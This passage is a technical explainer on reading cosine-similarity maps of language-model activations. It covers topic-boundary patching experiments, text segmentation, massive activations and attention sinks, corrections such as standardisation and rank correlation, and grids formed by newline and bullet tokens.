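In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) made similarity maps of texts in which they knew where the topic changed. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers, to write a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another, without headings. They generated 1,000 texts, 50 for each of 20 pairs of topics, and dropped a few that didn't follow the format. They averaged the results around the change of topic.

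Tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. Over the first 18 layers, the cosine similarity of attention outputs rose within paragraphs and fell between them. The difference faded from layer 30 onwards.

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the early layers gradually build an abstract representation of the topic. They suspect the difference fades in later layers because the model is producing text of a similar form for both topics. This fits the general tendency of the highest layers to represent the next token, since a prediction such as "the" or "of" depends little on the topic.

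The √(m/n) calculation suggests a simpler explanation for the blocks. If attention stays within each paragraph, the outputs will be similar within a paragraph and different between paragraphs, even if the model represents nothing about the topic. That could also explain why the contrast grows over the first 18 layers, if attention becomes more confined to the paragraph as it grows. The published attention weights are averages over all layers, so they can't show whether this happens.

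The topic always changed at a paragraph break in these texts, so the edge in the map could reflect either the new topic or the break itself. Telling these apart would require texts that change topic in the middle of a paragraph and texts that start a new paragraph on the same topic. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes most of the bright cells that come from repeated words, so the map of a single text will usually be messier.

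### Copying the paragraph break

Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the activations at a paragraph break affect what the model writes next, which a map can't show. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They saved every layer's activations at the double newline between the two paragraphs. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and a double newline, replaced the activations at that newline with the saved ones, and let the model continue.

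To measure the result, they used a separate model to turn each text into a single vector, then calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each new text and the original second paragraph.

| What the model was given | Mean distance to the original | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.973 | 0.060 |
| Blank prompt and the first token of the original paragraph | 0.616 | 0.293 |
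| Blank prompt and the first two tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Blank prompt with the copied activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

Comparing the copied activations with the first row alone would be unfair, because they include the final layer's activations, which more or less reveal the next token. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore added baselines that reveal one or two tokens. The copied activations still did better than the two-token baseline. With so many texts, the difference of 0.09 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), but it is less than half of either standard deviation.

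Two tokens can reveal a lot here, because a paragraph often opened with the name of its topic. Pochinkov and colleagues also informally tried dozens of more complex topics, and the newline often seemed to hold only part of the topic. For "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources, and for "astrophysics recent findings", it wrote about recent advances in artificial intelligence and its use in healthcare.

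They describe the results as evidence that the model plans ahead. The newline clearly contains usable information about the next paragraph, but the original prompt had named both topics. Attention could have copied the second topic's name from the prompt to the newline, which would be enough to start a paragraph on the right subject without a plan for the rest of it.

A follow-up, *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), also patched activations from up to ten tokens on either side of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics in Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between the generated text and the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the newline, 0.48 at the newline and 0.65 after it. Information about the new topic therefore appears quite suddenly, at the same place as the edge in the map.

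They also tested a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on more varied texts. The similarity to the original next paragraph was 0.43 with the copied activations, compared with 0.20 for a blank prompt and 0.50 when the prompt revealed five tokens. When the model had the whole preceding text, the similarity was 0.82. Copying the newline's activations therefore helps about as much as revealing a few tokens of the next paragraph, and much of the information that determines that paragraph is elsewhere.

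*ParaScopes* also gives a reason not to judge a layer's importance by the contrast in its map. In a model with 42 layers, the researchers combined the lower layers' activations from a text about to turn to kidney disease with the upper layers' activations from a text about to turn to monster trucks, and also did the reverse. They moved the dividing line up one layer at a time to see which layers decided the topic. Layers up to 25 had almost no effect, and layers 25 to 35 had the most. In the maps of Gemma 2 9B, however, the difference between paragraphs built up over the first 18 layers and was already fading by layer 30. The comparison is rough, because the experiment used one pair of topics and activations from the residual stream, while the maps show attention outputs.

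In other kinds of text, a line break doesn't always hold the information that shapes the next line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested rhyming couplets by copying activations ("patching") between two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". If patching from the "fear" version into the "fright" version works, the second line rhymes with "fear", for example by ending in "appear". Patching the newline had a clear effect only in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, not in smaller Gemma 3 models or in Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Patching the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the models.

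### Cutting a text automatically

People used similarity maps to divide texts long before transformers existed. In *An Automatic Method of Finding Topic Boundaries* (1994), Reynar removed common words such as "the", then plotted a dot wherever the words at two positions matched. Squares appeared along the diagonal because words recur more often within a topic than between topics. His algorithm placed boundaries so that the area outside the squares contained as few dots as possible. He tested it on 660 newspaper articles joined in groups. When the algorithm could place a boundary after any sentence, it found 92% of the true boundaries to within three sentences, but only 30% of the boundaries it proposed were correct by that standard.

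Choi, in *Advances in domain independent linear text segmentation* (2000), represented each sentence by its word counts and compared all sentences by cosine similarity. He argued that the raw values are unreliable for short passages, and that they aren't comparable across a document because an introduction is less cohesive than a section on one subject. He replaced each value in the similarity map with its rank among the surrounding values. He measured error as the chance of misjudging whether two points a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment. On his largest test set, the error rate was 12% with ranks, compared with 21% for a similar algorithm that used raw cosines.

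A project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried a simpler rule on the hidden activations of Mistral 7B. The rule computes the cosine similarity between token activations at a chosen layer and starts a new chunk where the similarity drops below a threshold. It uses only the text so far, so it can run while the model is writing. The breaks fell at sensible places, but the project examined heat maps of only about two texts and gave no error rate.

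In the worked example, a threshold of 0.6 would separate the two topics, since neighbouring tokens score 0.75 within a topic and 0.25 across the break. With the larger shared part, the scores are 0.92 and 0.77, and the same threshold would miss the break. A threshold that works at one layer may therefore fail at another. Choi's ranks would avoid this, because adding a constant to every cell doesn't change the order of their values.

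It also helps to compare each token with the average of the current chunk rather than with the previous token alone. In the example with the smaller shared part, the score for a token on the same topic then rises towards 0.87 as the chunk grows, while a token on a new topic scores about 0.29. A single unusual token can still cause a false break, but it affects the next token's comparison less.

### Vocabulary and random weights

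Even if the chunks match what a reader would call a topic or genre, the match may come from vocabulary alone. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, part of the same project, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested how well simple classifiers could recognise a chunk's genre from its average activation. Mistral 7B wrote texts from 669 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo divided them into chunks and labelled each as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. People checked the labels. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no errors. On a collection of web texts in eight categories, the best score was 0.71.

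As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of Mistral with random weights. The classifiers did worse on this copy, and the paper concludes that the trained model represents genre. The project's own assessment was more sceptical because the random model did surprisingly well, which suggested that the classifiers relied more on spurious correlations than on anything meaningful Mistral had learned.

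A random network can do well because its activations still depend on the input words. Code contains brackets and instructions contain words like "add" and "press", so chunks of different genres have different average activations even if the network has learned nothing. The same control would be useful for similarity maps, because blocks that also appear in a model with random weights can't be evidence of what the model learned in training. The colour scale would need adjusting, since the cosines in a random network can be very close to 1.

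The project also used heat maps to judge predictions. It trained networks to predict the vector of a later passage from the vector of an earlier one, then plotted the cosine similarity between every prediction and every true vector. Good predictions should produce a bright diagonal, because each would be most similar to its own target. A single-layer network gave a cleaner diagonal than a more complex one, even when the complex one had a lower loss (prediction error). The maps also had strong horizontal stripes, because the predictions hardly varied from one text to another. A network can lower its average error by always predicting a vector close to the average target, which produces no diagonal.

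## How a few large coordinates can dominate a map

Consider two unrelated activations with 4,096 coordinates each. In 4,095 of the coordinates the values are random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The remaining coordinate is 200 in both vectors. The products of the random values nearly cancel, so the dot product is about 200², or 40,000. Each vector has a squared length of about 40,000 + 4,095, which gives

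cosine ≈ 40,000 / 44,095 ≈ 0.91.

The cosine would be about 0 without the shared coordinate. With it, even two vectors with opposite values in the other 4,095 coordinates have a cosine of 0.81, so those coordinates can only move the cosine between 0.81 and 1.

A large coordinate can also hide a similarity. Suppose two vectors of 4,096 values are identical except for one coordinate, which is 200 in the first and 1 in the second. Their cosine is only 0.32.

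Real activations contain coordinates this extreme. Rogue dimensions are coordinates so large or variable that they dominate cosine similarity throughout a layer, and they can brighten an entire map. Massive activations are extreme values at only a few positions, and they produce isolated bright cells and dark stripes.

### Splitting a cosine by coordinate

A cosine is a sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution per coordinate:

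c_i = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), with c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_d = cos(u, v).

In the first example, the large coordinate contributes 0.91 to the similarity and the other 4,095 together contribute about 0. A reader can check any bright cell in a map by computing each coordinate's contribution and sorting them to see whether the similarity comes from a few coordinates or thousands.

A layer's anisotropy, a measure Kawin Ethayarajh introduced in 2019, is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of its activations. It is near 0 if random activations point in unrelated directions and near 1 if they all point roughly the same way. Like a single cosine, anisotropy is a sum of contributions from each coordinate. Because the two activations in a random pair are independent, a coordinate adds much to the average only if its mean is far from 0.

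Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied this split to four older models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model and drew 500,000 random pairs of activations from each layer. They deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosines, and calculated r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. An r² near 1 means that mostly the same pairs look similar with or without the coordinate.

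| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |

In XLNet's layer 10, too, a single coordinate accounted for 99% of the average cosine similarity. The largest coordinate in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

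The last two columns of the table measure different problems. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant raises every cosine but barely changes which pairs are most similar, so adjusting the colour scale makes the map readable. A coordinate with a large variance determines which pairs look similar, and no colour scale can fix that. GPT-2's largest coordinate in layer 12 is mostly of the first kind, although deleting the top three coordinates there reduced r² to 0.232. BERT's largest coordinate in layer 11 is of the second kind. If a coordinate had a mean of 0 and a huge variance, the anisotropy would look harmless, but the map would show little except that coordinate.

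After deleting the top five coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel found that anisotropy was no higher than 0.25 in any layer of any model. They concluded that anisotropy in these models comes from a few coordinates rather than the space as a whole. A few coordinates also dominated Euclidean distance, so using it instead of cosine similarity would not have helped.

The largest coordinates often responded to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of activations from the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, regardless of the tokens, compared with 0.623 for pairs from other positions. Later research on massive activations explains why.

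### How a model produces massive activations

Sun and colleagues traced the largest coordinates through several Llama and Qwen models and found that, at a few positions, a handful jump to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer adds these large values to the residual stream. Later blocks contribute far less to those coordinates, usually by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the values persist through most of the network. The feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer then cancels them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the jump comes in the seventh of 36 layers. Maps of the first layers, the middle layers and the last layer can therefore look very different even if the model's representation of the text changes gradually.

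These models use a gated version of the feed-forward block:

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h).

Here h is the normalised input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly 0. At the affected positions in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input so little that Sun and colleagues leave it out. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products in which h appears twice, so it grows with the square of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction s accounts for almost all of this sum:

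output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²(s, h).

The second step holds because normalisation gives h a length of √d. With 4,096 coordinates, a random h has an average cos² of 1/4,096 and produces an output of about λ_k, while an h that points exactly along s produces 4,096 times as much. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become massive together, and their ratios to one another stay almost fixed at the ratios of their λ_k.

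Whether a position develops massive activations therefore depends on how close its input is to s. The token at the first position can attend only to itself, so every attention weight there is 1 and the attention block reduces to a fixed matrix that is the same for every text. That matrix turns almost any token towards s. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the first position and found that between 98.4% (Qwen 2.5) and 99.93% (Qwen 3) of them developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

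Delimiter tokens such as full stops and newlines can reach the same state later in a text. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the gain of the early normalisation steps, so the gain multiplies their largest coordinates by its own largest values. The normalised vector is then unusually long, which leads many heads to attend mostly to the token itself. The delimiter therefore receives little information from other tokens, much like a first token, and the same fixed matrix turns it towards s.

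### Why these positions look the same

Suppose one position has values of 1,000 and −600 in two massive coordinates and another has 800 and −480, which is the same ratio. Even if the other 4,094 coordinates are unrelated between the two positions and have a variance of 1, the cosine is 0.996. Normalising doesn't change the cosine. It divides the first vector by about 18, which shrinks its ordinary coordinates from a typical size of 1 to about 0.05 but leaves the massive ones at 55 and −33. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector from both positions. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the activations at such positions differed before the feed-forward block that creates the massive values and had cosines close to 1 after it.

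The model's attention heads can use this constant vector. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when its output wouldn't be useful. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token or a delimiter, which researchers call an attention sink. A position whose normalised vector hardly varies between texts works well as a sink because it always produces nearly the same key.

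The direction is stable across both texts and layers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks. After the layer where the spike appears, the first position's activation pointed in almost the same direction across inputs. Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text token, so the inputs began with different tokens, and the shared direction can't simply be the embedding of one token.

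### What it looks like in a map

In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama 3.2-3B that receives compressed audio and video followed by a text instruction. In a similarity map of layer 5, positions 0, 20 and 21 had very high cosine similarities with each other and were nearly orthogonal to every other position. All three had massive activations in the same coordinates.

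A reader who didn't know about massive activations could easily misread this map. Positions 20 and 21 are adjacent, so they form a small bright square on the diagonal that looks like a two-token segment. The bright cells linking them to position 0 look like a return to the opening subject. The rest of their rows and columns form dark stripes, which could suggest that the two tokens are unrelated to the surrounding text. All three patterns come from a few coordinates and don't show how the other 3,000 or so compare.

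In these speech models, the later sinks were at tokens with little meaning, such as the markers that open and close the audio and video. The sink at the first position was already present in the original language model, but the others appeared only during fine-tuning. A map of a fine-tuned model can therefore contain bright cells that are missing from a map of the original.

Anand and colleagues also rotated the activations at positions 20 and 21 towards those of ordinary positions, without changing their lengths, and the sinks and massive activations disappeared. Rotating the ordinary activation at position 10 towards that of position 0 created both there. They conclude that alignment with the first token is the root cause. But the massive activations arise in layer 2, and rotating a vector after that layer also copies the large coordinates, so such a test can't separate the alignment from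 the coordinates that produce it.

### A revised mechanism

Sun and colleagues' derivation assumes that SiLU changes its input very little. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested this at the first position in six models. If the assumption held, the vectors before and after SiLU would have a cosine close to 1 and nearly equal lengths. They judge that only Llama 2 7B approximately satisfies it, with a cosine of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine was 0.23 and the ratio 0.16.

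They trace the spike to one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four, while all the first token's other coordinates were below 2 in size. If one input coordinate has a large value x, SiLU switches off the hidden units with negative gate weights for that coordinate, and in the remaining ones both factors grow in proportion to x. The output therefore approaches

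FFN(h) ≈ x² y*,

where y* depends only on the model's weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, y* comes almost entirely from a single column of W_down, and that column has the shape of a massive activation.

To test this, they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved to coordinate 894, and the output had massive activations. Moving the largest value to coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none. The trigger is at a different coordinate in each model, and in some models the value there has to be strongly negative.

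A further experiment suggests that one coordinate doesn't control everything. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first position in ten ordinary sentences and measured the share of attention that position received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 with the original value and stayed close to that for every replacement down to −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. An ordinary token has a value near 0 in this coordinate and doesn't become an attention sink, so something else about the first token must also contribute, at least to the sink.

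In both accounts, an early feed-forward block writes a nearly fixed pattern at certain positions, and the pattern is large enough to determine the cosine similarities a map shows for those positions.

### Newer architectures

Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each remaining full attention layer. They used five types of linear attention at two model sizes, with one full attention layer in every 12. For every combination of type and size, the peak was in the expected layer in at least 99.4% of cases across 500 texts.

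The closer together the peaks are, the higher the values between them stay. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses Gated DeltaNet, the values between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak when one layer in 12 had full attention, and 78% when one in three did. The second figure is close to the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues saw the same pattern in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Two neighbouring layers in a hybrid can therefore give very different maps of the same text, and an anisotropy measured at one layer may not apply to the next.

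Design choices can also shrink the spikes. Sun and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The largest activation in the standard design was 3,818. An extra normalisation step at the output of each block reduced it to 520, and a gate that scales each attention head's output according to the current activation reduced it to 186. Neither change made the models worse at predicting text. The extra normalisation left the attention sinks almost unaffected, while the gate removed most of them, so sinks and spikes are distinct even though they often occur together.

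Su and colleagues found that gating made the spikes in hybrids much smaller but didn't eliminate them, and Qwen3.5, which has such gates, still shows the pattern. Smaller spikes may still be a problem for a map, because by the arithmetic at the start of this section, a value of about 200 is enough if the typical coordinate is close to 1.

### Does the model need these coordinates?

The simplest way to handle the large coordinates is to delete them, and Timkey and van Schijndel's second experiment seemed to support this. They set one coordinate at a time to 0 in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine changed the predictions very little. In BERT, there was less of a mismatch between the coordinates' influence on the cosine and their influence on the predictions.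 They concluded that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't dominate the model's behaviour.

Interventions throughout the network have had much larger effects. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed three massive coordinates at 0 or at their median after every layer. The prediction loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B. Fixing three random coordinates instead raised it by at most 0.18. The sample was only eight texts, but the differences are large. One of GPT-2's three coordinates was number 138, the one with the unusually large gains before the feed-forward blocks.

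Su and colleagues made a much smaller change to six hybrid models, setting the first token's four largest coordinates to 0 at the input to each full attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, with relative losses of 22% to 64% in individual models. When they deleted four random coordinates instead, which they tried in two of the models, scores stayed near normal.

These results are consistent with the 2021 experiment. By the last layer, the attention heads have already used a massive coordinate, so removing it there can be harmless. Li's results also show that the coordinates' effect on attention differs between models. Fixing the coordinates in Llama-3-8B reduced the average attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049, but in GPT-2 it stayed at 0.55 and in Pythia it rose slightly. GPT-2 and Pythia evidently form their sinks in another way, though they still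 depend on the coordinates for something.

Large coordinates can be essential to the model and still make a map misleading. Correcting the map changes only the copy of the activations used for comparison, not the model. If the study is about the large coordinates, the uncorrected map may be the right one.

### Why layer normalisation doesn't solve the problem

Layer normalisation does little to stop a few large coordinates from dominating. Rescaling a vector doesn't change its cosines with other vectors, and subtracting the mean hardly helps. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 3,000 and the others are random values with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean is only about 0.7.

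Only the gain could still reduce a large coordinate's share of the squared length. To bring a coordinate of 3,000 down to half, its gain would have to be about 1/47 of the others. Shi and colleagues argue that after the spike appears, the gain before attention mostly amplifies coordinates that already dominate, so the direction stays nearly the same. Because the gain is the same at every position, one small enough to offset the spike would also shrink the coordinate where it has an ordinary value and may carry information.

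The map needs a correction that either compares each coordinate with its usual values at other positions or limits how much any single coordinate can count.

### Five corrections

In the table, μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i at one layer, measured over a large set of texts. The vectors p_1, p_2, ... are the principal components, the mutually perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most.

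| Correction | Formula | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the corpus mean | x − μ | One average vector per layer | A highly variable coordinate still dominates |
| Standardise | (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i | A mean and a standard deviation per coordinate | Coordinates that hardly vary count as much as informative ones |
| Remove the top D principal components | x − μ − Σ (p_j·(x − μ)) p_j, for j = 1 to D | The components and a choice of D | It can remove meaning along with the distortion |
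| Rank correlation | Correlation of rank(u) and rank(v) | Only the two vectors | It discards the sizes of the differences |
| Mask positions | Leave out x if max x_i² / Σ x_j² is above a threshold | A threshold | The map has nothing to show at those positions |

**Subtracting the mean** fully corrects the example that opened this section. The coordinate is 200 in both vectors, so if its average is also 200, subtracting the mean reduces both the coordinate and the cosine to 0. It works less well on massive activations. Suppose one position in 128 has a value of 3,000 in some coordinate and the others have values around 0. The mean is then 23.4. Subtracting it hardly changes the value of 3,000, but it gives every ordinary position a value of about −23.4, which raises the cosine between unrelated ordinary positions from 0 to 0.12. Leaving the extreme positions out of the average avoids this.

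**Standardising** handles the same case much better. The coordinate has a standard deviation of about 264, so a value of 3,000 becomes 11.3, and the cosine between two unrelated positions with the spike falls from 0.9995 to 0.03. The correction should use the residual stream before RMSNorm. After RMSNorm, the spike has already shrunk the other 4,095 coordinates at those positions to about 0.02. Standardising can't restore them, because it uses the same σ_i at every position, and the cosine is still about 0.99.

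Dividing by σ_i can also amplify noise, because a coordinate that varies by a thousandth of the usual amount gets the same weight as any other. The model makes no such adjustment, so a standardised map shows how activations differ relative to each coordinate's usual variation, not how similar they are as inputs to the next block.

**Removing principal components** catches distortions that run along a mixture of coordinates, which standardising can miss. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath proposed the method in 2018 as "all-but-the-top". They suggested removing about one component for every hundred coordinates, which means 7 for GPT-2 and about 41 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The method can remove differences in topic as well as distortions. If the components are computed from the text in the map, and that text switches between two subjects, the difference between the subjects may well be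 one of the first directions removed. As with the mean, it is safer to compute the components from other texts.

**Rank correlation** replaces each coordinate with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector, from 1 to d, and then correlates the two lists. Without ties, the result is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (r_i − s_i)² / (d(d² − 1)),

where r_i and s_i are the ranks of coordinate i in the two vectors. A value of 200 and a value of 3,000 both simply get the top rank. With 4,096 coordinates, a shared top rank adds only about 0.0007 to the correlation, compared with 0.91 for the cosine in the first example. Dividing a vector by its RMS doesn't change its ranks, so the method also works where standardising fails, provided the gain is left out. It doesn't remove a shared pattern that is spread over many coordinates, though, because that pattern shows up in the ranks as well.

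**Masking** removes the rows and columns of the affected positions from the map. Anand and colleagues count a coordinate as massive if it is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. That threshold is too high for this purpose, since a coordinate 200 times the typical size already produced a cosine of 0.91. A better criterion is the largest coordinate's share of the squared length, which was also 0.91 in that example, or the sum of the shares if several coordinates are massive. Masking suits massive activations but not rogue dimensions, which are large everywhere, so masking would remove every position.

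Masking can also remove the positions a researcher wants to study. Newlines are among the tokens that can develop massive activations, and in the patching experiments on Gemma 2 9B, the newline between two paragraphs carried usable information about the second paragraph. Masking is most useful as a first step, before computing the mean and standard deviation from the remaining positions. The researcher can then return the masked positions to the map.

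### How well the corrections work

To compare all of these except masking, Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the cosines between words agreed with people's ratings of how similar the words are. They used four sets of ratings, covering 4,577 word pairs in total, and averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences.

Standardising worked best, improving the agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped considerably in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosine. Removing seven principal components generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, while in GPT-2's last layer changing the number removed made no significant difference. Rank correlation improved the agreement in every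 layer of every model, though often by less than standardising or removing components.

The uncorrected cosines had also made it seem that the last layers lose much of the information about word meaning. After correction, cosines from the last layers matched people's ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The last layers still held the information, but in coordinates that barely affected the uncorrected cosine.

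This test used averaged word vectors from models much smaller than current ones. A similarity map compares single activations, and its user may care more about topics or formatting than about word meaning. A more relevant test would apply each correction to texts with known topic changes, such as the two-paragraph texts from Gemma 2 9B, and measure whether the edges in the map become sharper.

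## Newlines, delimiters and other formatting patterns

Formatting tokens recur throughout a text, so in a similarity map they often form a grid of bright cells away from the diagonal. Newlines and bullets each match others of their kind, and brackets or indented lines of code can too. The grid can look the same whether or not the model represents the format.

### The grid of a bulleted list

Take a shopping list with a heading and three items. If the tokeniser treats every newline and hyphen as a separate token, the list has 12 tokens:

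| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shopping" | ":" | newline | "-" | " apples" | newline | "-" | " bread" | newline | "-" | " milk" | newline |

The four newlines should give six bright pairs and the three hyphens another three. The pairs formed by " apples", " bread" and " milk" should be fainter, because the tokens differ. All these pairs are 3, 6 or 9 positions apart, so the bright cells form streaks parallel to the diagonal. A longer item such as " sourdough bread" would make the spacing uneven, but the newlines would still match each other.

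The tokeniser also affects the grid. Llama 3, for instance, merges a full stop and the double newline after it into one token, as Pochinkov and colleagues note in *ParaScopes*. The break after a paragraph that ends in a full stop is therefore a different token from the break after a heading that doesn't. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which compares several model families, counts any token that contains a newline as a newline. The same rule is useful for labelling the rows of a map.

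### Three causes of the same grid

The hyphens could match simply because they are the same token and so start from the same embedding, which remains part of the residual stream.

Repeated delimiters could also match because they share a massive activation, which is enough to bring their cosine close to 1.

Finally, the model may represent a structural role, for example by adding the same "start of a list item" vector to hyphens, asterisks and numbers. This is the only case in which the grid shows that the model represents the list as a list.

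*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models represent such roles. It labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. One label covers colons, bullets, newlines and other tokens that introduce or separate list items, especially in medical texts. However, T-Tech found that automatic labels often captured only part of what a feature tracked.

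Brightness alone doesn't show whether two positions share a role or only a token. As in the earlier example with topics, suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular vectors. Here there are four, each of length 1: one shared by all positions, one for the token, one for its role and one unique to the position. Two hyphens that begin list items share three of the four, so their cosine is 0.75. Without the role vector, they would share two of three, and their cosine would still be 0.67.

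### How much of its own token an activation retains

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured how much the token alone determines an activation. They ran about 38,000 prompts through several models and compared the activation at each prompt's last position with the activation the same token produces when it follows only a start-of-text marker. The marker is needed because almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first.

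The activation from the prompt and the activation of its last token alone had a high cosine similarity at every layer of every model tested. This is weak evidence by itself, because all activations may point in a similar direction. Stronger evidence comes from ranking the single-token activations of the whole vocabulary by their similarity to the activation from the prompt. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the prompt's last token or a near-copy that differed only in capitals or spaces. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

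Dooms and Wilhelm used this finding to change the sparse autoencoder. A standard one approximates an activation a as W_dec f(a) + b, where f(a) lists the strengths of the features, W_dec holds their directions and b is a constant vector. They added a per-token bias, a learned vector b_t for each token t:

a ≈ W_dec f(a) + b + b_t

With the bias, the features don't have to represent the token itself. This frees many features, because an estimated 35% to 45% of those in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The autoencoder with the bias needed about 25% fewer active features for the same accuracy.

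The learned biases also work as reference vectors. According to the discussion under the online version of *Tokenized SAEs*, the bias closest to an activation identified the last token of a 128-token prompt 98% of the time in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 88% of the time in layer 10. Identical tokens should therefore produce bright cells even deep in a model, without any effect from formatting.

### Separating the causes

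Four checks help to identify the cause of a grid:

| Check | Identical tokens | Massive activation | Structural role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the large coordinates | Grid remains | Grid disappears | Grid remains |
| Then subtract each token's average activation | Grid disappears | Already gone | Grid remains if the token has several roles |
| Compare layers | Present from the input onwards | Appears suddenly at one layer | Develops as attention brings in context |
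| Compare different tokens with the same role | Dark cells | Bright only if both have the massive activation | Bright cells |

The order of the first two checks matters because subtracting the average before removing the large coordinates can split the newlines into two groups. Suppose half of all newlines have a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other half have a value near 0. Subtracting the average leaves about 500 in one half and about −500 in the other, so cosines are near 1 within each half and near −1 between them.

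Comparing the newlines with the first position in the text is often another way to spot massive activations on a map. If the newlines match that position as closely as they match each other, the match probably comes from a few large coordinates, since the first token is usually neither a newline nor a bullet.

Subtracting token averages works best for tokens with several uses. In the example with four vectors, subtracting the average hyphen should leave only the role vector and the unique vector, which gives two bullets a cosine of 0.5. But if half of all hyphens begin list items, the average contains half of the role vector, and the cosine falls to 0.2. If all hyphens begin list items, the subtraction removes the role vector along with the token vector. Newlines are particularly difficult because they nearly always have the same role, ending a line.

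The subtraction can also remove meaning. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that removing the single-token directions before the autoencoder computed its features tended to stop a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge from responding to the words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge".

Comparing different tokens avoids this problem. One can rewrite the list with asterisks or numbers and check whether their activations match those of the hyphens, then check whether either set matches a hyphen inside a word like "well-known". If the activations encode a structural role, a bullet hyphen should resemble a bullet asterisk more than the difference between their token averages would suggest. But the token embeddings of "-" and "*" may already be similar, so the comparison should start at the input and show that the similarity grows in later layers.

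### Counting characters in a line

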